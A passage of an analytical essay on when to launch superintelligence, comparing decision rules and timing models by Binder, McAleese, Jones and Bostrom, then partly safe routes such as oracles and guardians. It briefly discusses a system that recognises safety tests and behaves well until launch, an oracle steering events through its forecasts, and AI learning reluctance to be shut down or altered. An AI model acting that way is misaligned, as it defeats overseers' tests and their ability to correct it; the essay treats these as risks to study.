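The ranking also depends on the invented figures. In the last row, alignment-first stays ahead only if its chance in the hard world is above 0.175. Someone who doubts that governments could keep up a pause for decades might put that chance lower, and would then prefer the partly safe route with the same beliefs about alignment. Someone who gives great weight to deaths during the wait might think the table understates the harm of delay under alignment-first by more than 0.055 in every world, and would then also prefer the partly safe route.

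### Rules that do without probabilities

Some people object that nobody has good enough evidence to assign these probabilities. One alternative is to choose the route whose worst result is best. The worst result is 0.02 for capability-first, 0.05 for the partly safe route and 0.45 for alignment-first, so anyone who follows this rule chooses alignment-first.

The rule is defensible when probabilities would be little more than guesses, the worst outcome is intolerable, and the cautious option is still acceptable if the danger turns out to be small. All three conditions hold in the table. But the rule ignores how much caution lowers the chances in the easy world. If alignment-first had a 0.06 chance in the hard world instead of 0.45, followers of the rule would still choose it over the partly safe route, even if the easy world were almost certain. They would gain 0.01 in the hard world and lose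 0.08 in the easy one.

Another rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between the result of a choice and the best available result in the same world. The maximum regret is 0.43 for capability-first development, in the hard world, and 0.40 for the partly safe route. For alignment-first development it is 0.10, from waiting needlessly in the easy world, so this rule also favours alignment-first development.

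Limiting regret is easier to defend to people who want an early launch, because it counts needless delay as a loss, as well as catastrophe. It suits a government that will later have to answer both to them and to people who wanted to wait. Its result also depends more on whether a pause would work. If alignment-first had less than a 0.15 chance of working in the hard world, the partly safe route would have the smallest maximum regret.

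A committee could apply the same rule to its members' beliefs. Suppose each row of probabilities in the previous table is one member's view. If each member averages the results using their own probabilities, the partly safe route is at most 0.055 below that member's best choice, compared with 0.075 for alignment-first and 0.156 for capability-first. This makes the partly safe route a reasonable compromise among people who each trust one of these estimates. Someone who trusts none of them and compares results world by world has more reason to choose alignment-first.

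Giving every world in the table the same probability assumes a one in three chance that alignment is close to impossible. That is a strong opinion, though equal probabilities may look like a neutral response to ignorance. They put alignment-first well ahead, at 0.70 against 0.58 for the partly safe route, but this result can change with the number of worlds people choose to include.

### Accepting missed chances to avoid false confidence

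In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley (2019) proposes a rule for researchers that resembles choosing the option with the best worst case. A false positive is believing that an alignment method will work when it will fail, and a false negative is giving up on a method that would have worked. A false negative delays the benefits of AI, but a false positive could cause an existential catastrophe, so Worley argues that researchers should accept more false negatives in exchange for fewer false positives.

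Worley applies this mainly to philosophical assumptions that designers cannot avoid and nobody can check. Because people cannot judge which assumption is most likely to be true, they should choose the one that would do the least harm if false. The main example is whether moral facts exist. An AI system that learns human values has to settle conflicts between people, and the designers' assumption about moral facts affects how it does so.

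Worley recommends building a system that stays undecided about whether moral facts exist, because it can work from people's shared preferences and still change its approach if it learns more. Suppose Alice wants to be the only one to eat cake and Bob wants to be the only one to eat pie. A system that believes, as a matter of moral fact, that people should treat others as they wish to be treated might conclude that Alice should have no cake, since she wants nobody else to have any, and that Bob should have no pie for the same reason. If there are no moral facts, both go without needlessly. A system built to deny moral facts would avoid this mistake, but if such facts exist, it might settle disputes by a fairness rule that Alice and Bob happen to share and that only partly matches the true one.

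Worley accepts that if moral facts exist, staying undecided about them may be a much less direct route than assuming they do, and that a general preference for avoiding false confidence means giving up good methods. The argument also depends on outcomes being either very good or catastrophic, with little in between. A partly aligned future that people could later improve would be a much smaller loss than extinction, so the risk of it would justify less caution.

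Worley doesn't say how many missed chances are worth accepting to prevent one false success, and a developer who would accept any number would never launch anything. In the illustrative table, alignment-first is 0.08 worse than the partly safe route in the easy world and 0.40 better in the hard one. If there is no middling world, those figures make alignment-first worthwhile when the hard world is at least a fifth as likely as the easy one. People still need at least rough probabilities to defend any particular degree of caution.

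### Where effort counts most

Under Worley's advice, researchers would prepare for the worst. In 2023, Anthropic instead planned to focus on scenarios of intermediate difficulty, where it thought safety research was most likely to have an outsized effect. It thought that catastrophe was unlikely if alignment was easy, whatever Anthropic did, and that research would make little difference if alignment was hopeless.

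The reasoning is sound for work that has no harmful side effects. Suppose the probabilities are again 60%, 35% and 5%, and that one research programme would raise the chance of success by 0.10 in the middling world, while another would do the same in the hard world. The first raises the overall chance of success by 0.035 and the second by 0.005, so a laboratory with money for only one should fund the first. This is consistent with basing the choice between the partly safe route and alignment-first on the hard world, because that choice makes a large difference there, whereas research may not.

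The advice fails when people use it to justify building more capable systems. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* warns that strategies which are necessary in an easy world can cause an existential catastrophe in a hard one. Suppose a programme raises the chance of success by 0.10 in the middling world but, by speeding up AI development, lowers it by 0.20 in the hard world. If the middling world has a 35% chance and the hard one 5%, the programme raises the overall chance of success by 0.025. If those chances are 30% and 20%, it lowers the overall chance by 0.01. A laboratory that assumed it was in the middling world would run the programme in both cases.

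Safety methods can themselves have such side effects. RLHF makes models more useful and easier to sell, and if it is not enough to align them, it may hide the faults that remain. Olah suggested working on whatever lies just beyond current safety practice, then moving up the scale. The follow-up essay argues against this approach for people who expect alignment to be very hard. It argues that laboratories will perfect the easier methods anyway because customers want reliable products, so a pessimist who helps them may mainly be helping to conceal the problem. This objection does not apply if researchers have to master an easier method before attempting a harder one.

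Effort can also change how risky a given level of difficulty is. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, believes risk depends heavily on how hard people try. He thinks political will for international coordination and large investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. On this view, the figures for each route depend on effort, and a well-funded, partly safe route could do better than a neglected alignment-first one.

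### Learning before committing

A developer who knew which world was real could choose the best route for it. With probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%, the average would be 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.873, compared with 0.823 for the best choice made without knowing. Perfect knowledge of the difficulty would therefore raise the average by about 0.05. The gain is the same with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, but only 0.02 for someone who is already 95% sure that alignment is easy.

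This gain can justify a long wait, depending on whose losses count. If each year of waiting reduces every figure in the table by 1 in 40, the yearly death rate in Bostrom's basic model, the knowledge is worth a delay of a little over two years. At the current death rate, it is worth a delay of nearly eight years. If the only loss from waiting is a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of existential catastrophe, it is worth a delay of 58 years.

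Real tests are imperfect, and an imperfect test can be useless. Suppose a test gives a warning in half of all hard worlds and never gives a false alarm. Someone who starts with a 20% belief in the hard world should lower it to about 11% if the test gives no warning. But alignment-first is still the best choice at 11%, so they would choose it whatever the result. The test would have to detect about 69% of hard worlds before the lack of a warning could justify switching to the partly safe route.

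That standard may be hard to meet if the worst worlds look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* argues that the resources needed to check whether a method works rise exponentially with the difficulty of alignment. Good scores on tests of truthfulness are enough in easy worlds, but in hard ones, where a mistake would do the most damage, even long and realistic simulations combined with inspection of a model's internal workings may give false security.

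Hubinger's estimates show how experience can reduce uncertainty about alignment without removing it. At the start of 2024 he gave a 5% to 10% chance that training models to predict text would by itself cause catastrophic misalignment, and by late 2025 he had lowered this to between 1% and 5%. He had given 20% to 25% to a different danger, from training systems heavily on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. He still considered this the most worrying danger because developers had done little training of that kind, so the experience that reassured him about text prediction could not show how likely it was.

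Beliefs can also change quickly. According to Transformer, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, even without further progress on alignment. Another discovery could raise such estimates again. A developer who waits can still launch a superintelligence later, but may be unable to withdraw it after launch if the news is bad. This is a reason to delay even when launching now looks slightly better on present beliefs, provided that people will learn something useful in the meantime.

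The objection to waiting is that building more capable systems may be the only way to learn how difficult alignment is. Anthropic argued that some serious problems might arise only in systems near human ability, and that researchers who stay far behind the frontier cannot study them. But a laboratory that expects larger models to surprise it cannot promise that the surprises will be harmless. One possible solution is to reproduce the suspected failures in weaker systems. Researchers already do this with "model organisms", models they deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the fault and test remedies. Such experiments can show at little risk that a failure is possible, though the remedies might not carry over to stronger systems after a sharp left turn.

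Evidence about the difficulty of alignment is also useful only if it changes what people do. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* argues that clear evidence of an Apollo-sized problem would justify spending on that scale, about $200 billion in today's money, and that evidence of a problem like P versus NP would make an enforced pause the only rational course. Developers can act on the second kind of evidence only if a pause is possible. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how AI was speeding up the company's own AI development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes its call for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" so that alignment research could keep up. If nobody can stop when a test fails, developers will carry on as they would have without the test.

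A pause allows time for safety work, so it may be worthwhile even if the difficulty of alignment remains unknown. In the discussion of *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, a commenter guesses that a well-run pause of one year at a moderately competent laboratory would cut the risk from around 40% to 20%, compared with a token effort. Assuming Bostrom's death rate of 1 in 40, the pause would raise a person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 60% to 78%. The commenter has very low confidence in these risk estimates, but the pause would break even for that person if it reduced the risk by only about 1.5 percentage points.

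## Mathematical models of when to launch

People can judge a one-year pause by comparing a year's gain in safety with a year's risk of dying. They can choose a launch date by repeating the comparison for each later year until the risk outweighs the gain. Binder, McAleese, Jones and Bostrom have each modelled this choice or one close to it. Their answers range from launching at once to waiting for decades, mostly because they disagree about how much harm a year of waiting does.

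### Models that count only survival

Binder's 2021 model is the simplest. As Bostrom summarises it, background risk accumulates every year until launch, and the launch adds a single large risk. The best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the rate at which background risk accumulates. The aim is only to maximise humanity's chance of reaching a safe launch, so individual deaths during the wait do not affect the best date.

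Let p be the risk that a launch today fails, and b the background risk per year. A launch today succeeds with probability 1 − p. If a year of safety work lowers launch risk by d, a launch next year succeeds with probability (1 − b) × (1 − p + d), because humanity first has to survive the year. If we ignore the product of b and d, which is tiny, waiting is better if d is greater than b × (1 − p).

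Suppose safety work removes a constant share k of the remaining launch risk each year, so d = k × p. Waiting is then better while p is above b ÷ (k + b), and the best policy is to launch when p falls to that level.

If launch risk starts at 20%, safety progress is 10% a year and background risk is 0.1% a year, the threshold is 0.001 ÷ 0.101, or just under 1%. Launch risk takes about 30 years to fall that far. Humanity's chance of success rises from 80% for an immediate launch to 92% after 10 years, 95% after 20 and 96% after 30, then slowly declines. Any launch between 20 and 45 years from now comes within one percentage point of the best result. In this model, launching now would be a bad mistake, but there is little reason to prefer 2050 to 2065.

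The result depends heavily on background risk. At 1% a year, the threshold is 9% and the best delay is eight years. At 0.01% a year, the best delay is 53 years. If background risk never goes away, launching eventually becomes the better choice however dangerous it is, because humanity would otherwise be certain to die out. With a launch risk of 20% and a background risk of 0.1% a year, waiting more than about 223 years cannot be worthwhile, since by then background risk alone would have a 20% chance of ending humanity.

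The rule compares only one year with the next, so it can fail when safety progress is uneven. A developer might launch during a lull, just before a breakthrough that would have made waiting worthwhile.

The acceptable launch risk also differs between actors. A government that fears nuclear attack might put its own yearly risk of destruction at 1% and would launch once the launch risk fell to 9%, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until it fell to 1%. Publishing a technique that cut launch risk from 12% to 8% might prompt that government to launch at once, which would leave the world less safe than if everyone had kept waiting.

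In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. This is higher than Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for the century because Ord assumed that people would work hard on the problem first. It is lower than the 90% or more that McAleese thought possible if nobody had done any alignment work. He also guessed that each year of research would lower the risk by about one percentage point, so alignment would take about 50 years.

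Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001% a year. A year's delay would reduce the risk from AI by 1 percentage point, which is 10,000 times as much. If these natural risks were the only other ones, waiting would clearly be right. But future technologies such as engineered organisms are a much larger threat. McAleese concludes that the choice depends on whether all other existential risks together exceed about 1% a year.

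His cut-off is a little low for the early years. When a launch has only a 50% chance of success, a catastrophe from another cause destroys only that 50% chance, so waiting is better if background risk is below 2% a year. He also assumes that each year of research removes the same amount of risk, which makes it always better to wait the full 50 years when background risk is below 1% a year. He considered diminishing returns, but guessed that a growing number of researchers and more relevant systems to study would offset them.

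McAleese calls these figures very uncertain but argues that accuracy to within a factor of ten is enough, because existential risks differ by several orders of magnitude. That accuracy is enough for the comparison with asteroids, but not when the competing risk is larger. If safety work lowered launch risk by only a tenth of a percentage point a year, a background risk of 0.3% would be enough to favour launching at once.

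### Growth against extinction

In a model by the economist Charles Jones (2024), as Bostrom summarizes it, a planner must decide how long to run AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

In a simplified version of the model, running the AI for another year makes people permanently richer by the growth rate but may kill them all. The extra year is worthwhile as long as the growth rate exceeds the extinction risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. That value rises as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them while life stays precious, so at some point the risk outweighs the gain.

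Suppose, as an invented example, that growth is 8% a year, the extinction risk is 1% a year, and a year of life is worth five years' consumption at today's incomes. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth eight years' consumption. With these assumptions, the stopping date depends on how much extra consumption adds to well-being. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount, the planner should stop after about 38 years, when people are 20 times richer and have run a 31% risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the planner should stop after five years, when people are 50% richer and have run a 5% risk.

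Jones also finds that a planner should tolerate far more risk if AI lowers death rates as well, because extra years of life keep their value better than extra goods. Hall and Jones gave the same reason in 2007 for why rich societies spend a growing share of their income on health. Bostrom cites a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who suggests that faster growth could improve humanity's long-run chances of survival, because we can already build dangerous technologies but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection.

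### Launching now or never

Bostrom's 2026 paper first compares launching at once with never launching, which gives the 97% threshold described earlier. The threshold uses two estimates of remaining life, both based on population statistics. World life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, a difference he rounds to 40 years. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a 0.05% to 0.08% chance of dying each year. If everyone had a constant annual risk of 0.07%, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

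The general formula also accounts for a better quality of life after launch. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence, m₁ the rate after a safe launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. An immediate launch raises expected quality-adjusted life if the risk is below 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀).

| Life expectancy after a safe launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
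|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

By this standard, a superintelligence that added only 20 years to people's lives would still justify a one in three risk that everyone dies. Bostrom notes that the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher, because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

However, some failures could be worse than death. Commenters on LessWrong gave the example of a small group that controls the AI and keeps everyone else in permanent servitude. If a failed launch were as bad for people as 1,400 good years are good, the threshold would fall from 97% to about 49%.

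### The best delay for people now alive

Launching now and never launching are seldom the only options, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait. A person who waits a year gains a little safety and one more year of ordinary life, but may die before the launch. As a share of the 1,400 years at stake, the gain is k × p + m₁, where p is the launch risk, k is the fraction of that risk removed by a year's wait, and m₁ is the extra year of life. The loss is m₀ × (1 − p), where m₀ is the chance of dying during the year. Waiting is better while p is above (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + k).

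This is almost the same as Binder's threshold, but with the individual death rate in place of background risk. Subtracting m₁ accounts for the value of the ordinary years before launch. The appendix to Bostrom's paper derives the same formula using calculus. He treats k as a continuous rate, so if risk falls by 10% a year, k is about 0.105, the threshold is 18.6%, and the wait from a 20% starting risk is eight months. If k is exactly 0.10, the threshold is 19.4% and the wait is three and a half months.

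The table compares the two models for the case worked out above, with a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year.

| | Maximising humanity's survival | Maximising the life expectancy of living people |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk while waiting | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Launch risk at the best date | just under 1% | about 19% |
| Best delay | about 30 years | 4 to 8 months |
| Humanity's chance of success | 96% | 81% |
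| Expected remaining life of a living person | about 680 years | about 1,120 years |

As in the earlier example of a one-year wait, the whole difference comes from whose losses count.

Compared with launching immediately, an eight-month delay adds less than one year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Waiting five years would shorten living people's life expectancy by about 2.4% and reduce launch risk to 12%. Someone who cares even a little about later generations should therefore wait much longer than the model's optimal delay. A LessWrong commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for everyone who comes after them. In this case, that would extend the wait to nearly 11 years and reduce launch risk to about 6%.

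A single calculation can also weigh the interests of people now alive against those of later generations. If a safe future for all later generations is worth as much as 1,400 more years of life for everyone now alive, the best delay before launch is about six and a half years. If it is worth ten times as much, the best delay is 21 years. Both figures assume a death rate of 1 in 40 and a yearly existential risk of 1 in 1,000.

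Bostrom calculates how long a delay would be best for people alive today, across a wide range of launch risks and rates of safety progress. The table shows a selection of his results.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% | Starting at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | at once | at once | at once | at once | at once |
| 1% | at once | at once | at once | 14.3 years | about 31 years |
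| 10% | at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The paper gives 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the same figure it gives for a starting risk of 80%. The formula in its appendix gives about 31 years for the 95% case.

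The best wait is longest when safety progress is fairly slow. If progress is fast, the work is soon done, and if it is negligible, people die during the delay while the system becomes almost no safer. In this table, launching immediately at a 95% risk is best only where further work would never make the system safer. At a 99% risk with no progress, the best policy is never to launch, because the risk is above the 97% threshold.

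### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Some people care less about what happens to them in the distant future, even apart from the chance that they will not live to see it. Bostrom represents this with a yearly discount rate. At 3%, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years are worth about 18. A safe launch is then less than twice as good as ordinary life, instead of 35 times as good, so people have much less reason to gamble on a launch.

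Discounting has the greatest effect when safety work is very slow. If the starting risk is 50% and falls by 0.1% a year, the best policy changes from launching immediately with no discounting to waiting 142 years with a 3% discount rate. Everyone now alive would be dead by then, so for them this policy is equivalent to never launching.

In the earlier calculation for all future lives, discounting shortened the acceptable wait because the years before launch had no value and delay only postponed the good years. Bostrom finds that discounting also shortens rather than lengthens the wait for living people if life after launch would be much better as well as longer, because impatient people want the improvement sooner.

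A better life after launch can shorten the wait only up to a point, because even if that life were infinitely good, people would still want the best chance of reaching it. Without discounting, and with safety progress of 10% a year, they would wait whenever launch risk is above about 19%.

People may also value their thousandth extra year less than their first. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. He models this by raising the discounted, quality-adjusted amount of life to the power 0.74, so doubling that amount multiplies its value by about 1.7.

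| Model of living people's interests | Best delay from 20% risk | Best delay from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount rate, and life after launch twice as good | at once | 6.7 years |
| The same, with risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

All four rows assume safety progress of 10% a year. The changes move the best launch date by a few years at most, which supports Bostrom's claim that the pattern is stable across these assumptions. But they all concern how living people value their own lives, and giving weight to later generations moves the date by decades.

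The allowance for risk aversion is also weak. The exponent comes from health economics, where estimates for length of life range from 0.65 to 0.85. Someone with an exponent of 0.74 would refuse the coin toss. But if they did not discount the future, the same person would give up 40 certain years for a 7% chance of living 1,400 years and a 93% chance of dying immediately. Very few people would, so an exponent that fits choices about ordinary lifespans probably does not fit choices about much longer ones. In one of Bostrom's risk-averse cases, with a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the best policy is to launch after 4.4 years at a risk of 48%.

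### Phases of safety progress

The models described so far assume that someone could launch AGI today and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom drops both assumptions in a model with several phases. Before AGI exists, launch risk falls by 5% or 10% a year. Once researchers have an AGI system, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about three and a half months, then 25% for a year, then 5% or 10% for five years, and 2% after that.

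In Bostrom's model, the risk falls from 20% to 10.5% in the first 1.3 years after AGI arrives. It then falls by only 5% of its current level each year, reaching about 8% after five more years. A short pause at the right moment is therefore worth much more than the same pause earlier or later. Across eight scenarios, each run with seven levels of starting risk, the best pause is usually a few months or a few years.

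These durations mostly reflect his assumptions about how long each phase lasts. Of the 44 cases in which he finds a pause worthwhile, 32 end exactly when a phase ends, after 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. If the burst of fast progress lasted three years instead of three months, the recommended pauses would be correspondingly longer. Nobody has observed such a burst, because nobody has had an AGI to study. The reasoning behind assuming one is plausible, but a government cannot use the model to determine how long to pause.

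Bostrom then lets the decision-maker shorten the period before AGI as well. Suppose AGI would otherwise arrive in ten years, with launch risk starting at 20% and falling by 5% a year until then. The best plan is to build AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years, which gives a 10.5% risk at launch. Keeping to the normal pace and pausing for 3.6 months would reduce the risk to 8.3% but delay launch by nine years. This result is the source of his advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

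That result assumes that the burst of progress would be just as large without the ten years of earlier work. If researchers need theories and tools from those years to make good use of the real system, hurrying would reduce the benefit. The paper's equations leave out this possibility.

The length of the pause also depends on the death rate. In the scenario where AGI is available immediately and later progress is slow, a starting risk of 80% justifies a pause of 6.3 years. If ordinary medicine brought everyone's death rate down to that of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as AGI existed, the pause would be 18 years, or 34 years with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. If the death rate doubled, perhaps because weaker AI systems had made the world more dangerous, the pause would be 2.6 years. Bostrom thinks a sudden change at that time is more likely to be a rise than a fall, since new treatments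 need long trials and take years to reach most people.

### Launch decisions with safety tests

During a pause, developers would learn about the system as well as make it safer. In Bostrom's last model, they do not know the launch risk when AGI arrives. They consider risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% equally likely, so their average estimate starts at 50%. They test the system each time safety work has lowered the risk by another fifth. Its chance of failing each test equals its current chance of causing catastrophe.

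By the time of the first test, safety work has reduced the average risk to 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, because dangerous systems seldom pass, and a failure raises it to about 64%. Such tests help identify very dangerous systems but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

When developers can test the system, the best plan is a rule for responding to the results rather than a fixed launch date. In Bostrom's scenario with immediate AGI and slow later progress, developers who follow such a rule launch after an average of 1.4 years if the system began at 1% risk and 8.9 years if it began at 99%. Without tests, they would pause for 3.9 years whatever the initial risk.

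| Scenario | Average delay without tests | Average delay with tests | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI now, slow later progress | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| AGI now, faster later progress | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| AGI in 5 years, faster progress | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |

Testing can increase the risk at launch, as in the middle row, because good results persuade developers to stop waiting. The outcome is still better on average, but the gains are small, between 0.06% and 3.6% of expected utility across the eight scenarios. Bostrom attributes this partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive.

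A larger problem is that Bostrom assumes dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones. A system that recognised the test and behaved well until launch would pass every time, so a pass would be much weaker evidence of safety than it is in his model. Tests also help only if developers are willing to act on a failure, as he stresses.

### Measured and assumed inputs

The models combine good population statistics with guesses about AI.

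| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Death rate of young adults | Official death records |
| Average of 40 years still to live | World population figures, rounded |
| Constant 1 in 40 yearly chance of death | Simplification of those figures |
| Declining value of extra years | Health studies of ordinary lifespans |
| Natural existential risk | Ord's estimate |
| Existential risk from other technologies | Judgement |
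| Launch risk and safety progress | Assumed ranges in Bostrom's models, a personal estimate in McAleese's |
| Speed and length of the phases, reliability of tests | Assumed |
| Discount rate, weight given to later generations | Choice of values |

Bostrom's results depend heavily on his constant death rate, which is more than three times the present one. At the actual rate of about 0.76% a year, the threshold for the standard case is 6% instead of 19%, and the best delay is 11 years instead of eight months. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. If it had reached 1% by launch, the best delay would be nearly nine years. His shortest delays therefore come largely from spreading deaths from old age evenly over people's lives, which makes many of them happen earlier than they would.

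The figure of 1,400 years matters much less. Some LessWrong commenters called it arbitrary, and one thought that a lifespan of a million years would favour an immediate launch in nearly every case. In the basic timing model, a million-year lifespan would raise the threshold in the standard case only from 18.6% to 19.2%, because with either lifespan the best choice is mainly the one that gives people the best chance of reaching it. The figure becomes important when it is small. If a safe launch raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the best delay would be about 11 years.

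Launch risk and the rate at which work reduces it matter in every model, but neither can yet be determined from observation. A single launch is also a simplification, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence might instead arrive through many small advances and deployments.

### Criticism of Bostrom's paper

Much of the reaction to the paper was hostile. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #156 Part 2*, called it highly disappointing. Häggström objected most strongly to the exclusion of future people, which astonished him because Bostrom's earlier work had done so much to make others care about them. He called the paper's statement that it covers only existing people a kind of deniability clause, because it lets Bostrom publish an argument for speed and then disown the conclusion. Häggström holds an author responsible for which half of an analysis he publishes first.

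On LessWrong, critics said that the choice of ethical view determined the answer. If only living people count and only AI can greatly extend their lives, they argued, then gambling on AI is obviously right. Bostrom replied that the paper is about existing people, as its title indicates, and that philosophers commonly work out the implications of one position at a time, as several of his earlier papers had done for the impersonal view. He also argued that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. His critics answered that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and store nuclear waste for centuries, and that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

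I think the critics are right that the result depends mostly on the ethical assumption, given the gap between eight months and 30 years. The calculation still has some use, because many people do care mainly about those now alive, and some commenters welcomed the paper because arguments about future generations often treat today's deaths as negligible. But a reader who takes "swift to harbor" as general advice is also accepting that ethical assumption.

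Häggström agrees with the critics mentioned earlier that the calculation leaves out much of what people want. He expects that if researchers asked ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, most would reject the question rather than name even 1%. Bostrom thinks concern for others roughly cancels out, because old people who want a delay for their grandchildren's sake are balanced by young people who want an early launch for their parents' sake. That argument covers only people who already exist, so it does not address concern for future generations. Häggström would also require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before any launch.

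Another commenter objected that the whole approach treats a 97% chance that everyone dies like the certain killing of 97% of people, even though almost everyone would find the killing monstrous. Bostrom denied that he had called such a risk acceptable. He also answered that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberate killing differently from allowing a technology to go ahead, and that many people object to very unequal outcomes even if everyone had the same chance beforehand. The commenter thought the later models, which often recommend launching at high risk, had the same problem. For example, with a starting risk of 50% and progress of 5% a year, the basic timing model recommends launching at a risk of 32%.

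The model recommends launching when risk falls to a certain level, and a year of safety work brings that level closer. It therefore does not imply endless delay. A commenter had asked whether, if people now should wait three years, the people alive next year would also decide to wait three years, and so on forever. Bostrom does see a different danger of endless postponement, because people often put off an unpleasant risk each time it comes due, and those in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer a later date.

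The most practically important objection is that the paper never estimates how likely medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence. It shows how lower death rates would change the best launch date, but leaves that case out of its main results. In discussion, Bostrom thought that AI short of superintelligence might help produce such medicine. He was less hopeful about freezing people after death for later revival, since very few choose it. In his model's standard case, halving the yearly death rate from 1 in 40 to 1 in 80 would lower the launch threshold from about 19% to 10% and lengthen the best delay from eight months to six and a half years.

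## The case for partly safe routes

Bostrom's models mostly treat the launch of a superintelligence as the end of the wait, but weaker AI could already be useful before then. Supporters of a partly safe route therefore think developers should build a more limited system before attempting full value alignment. A system that follows instructions, accepts correction or only answers questions may be much easier to build, and could help with the remaining alignment work. Building it first would also postpone the decision about whose values a superintelligence should have.

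On a partly safe route, developers have to succeed twice, first in building a limited system safely and then in using its help to build a fully aligned superintelligence. Suppose they have a 40% chance of success if they aim directly at a fully aligned superintelligence, and an 80% chance of building the limited system safely. The partly safe route is better if the limited system's help gives them more than a 50% chance of finishing the job, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. They could accept worse odds if a failed limited system did no lasting harm and they could try again, though critics who believe there is only one critical try would dispute that they could.

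### Systems that answer questions or carry out tasks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished between an "oracle", which only answers questions, a "genie", which carries out a command and waits for the next one, and a "sovereign", which pursues long-range goals without waiting for orders. A sovereign needs something close to full value alignment, whereas an oracle has to answer truthfully and have no stake in what people do with its answers.

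Indifference is hard to guarantee, because an oracle's users act on what it tells them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that an oracle built to maximise its long-run accuracy would have a reason to make the world more predictable. Some predictions also come true because people believe them. If an oracle forecasts a run on a bank, depositors may withdraw their money and cause one, but if it forecasts calm, they might stay calm. Either forecast could prove accurate, so requiring accuracy does not determine which one the oracle gives. Its users could instead ask what would happen if nobody read the answer. That removes the opportunity to steer events, but it makes the forecast least useful for the questions people most want to act on.

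An oracle also leaves people to ask the right questions, judge the answers and do the work themselves. Bostrom warned that an oracle would give its operator great power and little protection against foolish use. If people do not trust an oracle, it is safest to ask it questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check.

Yudkowsky's task-directed AI is close to Bostrom's genie. Its supporters usually imagine it performing a "pivotal act", a single task large enough to remove the danger from other AI. Yudkowsky has said he would accept a system that could do this with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith thinks the search for one decisive act is misleading, because many modest improvements by many people could achieve as much. If he is right, weaker and safer systems could be enough.

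Carlsmith notes that human beings, whether or not they are kind, are not especially willing to let others switch them off or alter them. A system trained to imitate human writing may learn the same reluctance, and developers may then have to counteract it to make the system accept correction.

### A temporary guardian

In 2011, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people that would have access to worldwide surveillance and command a large force of robots. It would stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its mission, and would work to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Its makers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that most people would strongly oppose if they knew about it in advance. Within 200 years it would hand control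 to a more intelligent AI.

A guardian that succeeded would lower both the death rate and background risk, which are the main costs of waiting.

Goertzel limits the guardian's intelligence and how long it rules, but hardly limits its power. A fault in its goals could do almost as much damage as a fault in a sovereign's, and its inhibitions would have to hold for two centuries. The guardian has to judge what most people would oppose, which already requires a good understanding of human values. Everyone would also have to live under global surveillance and give up more capable AI for as long as the guardian ruled.

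### Separate services

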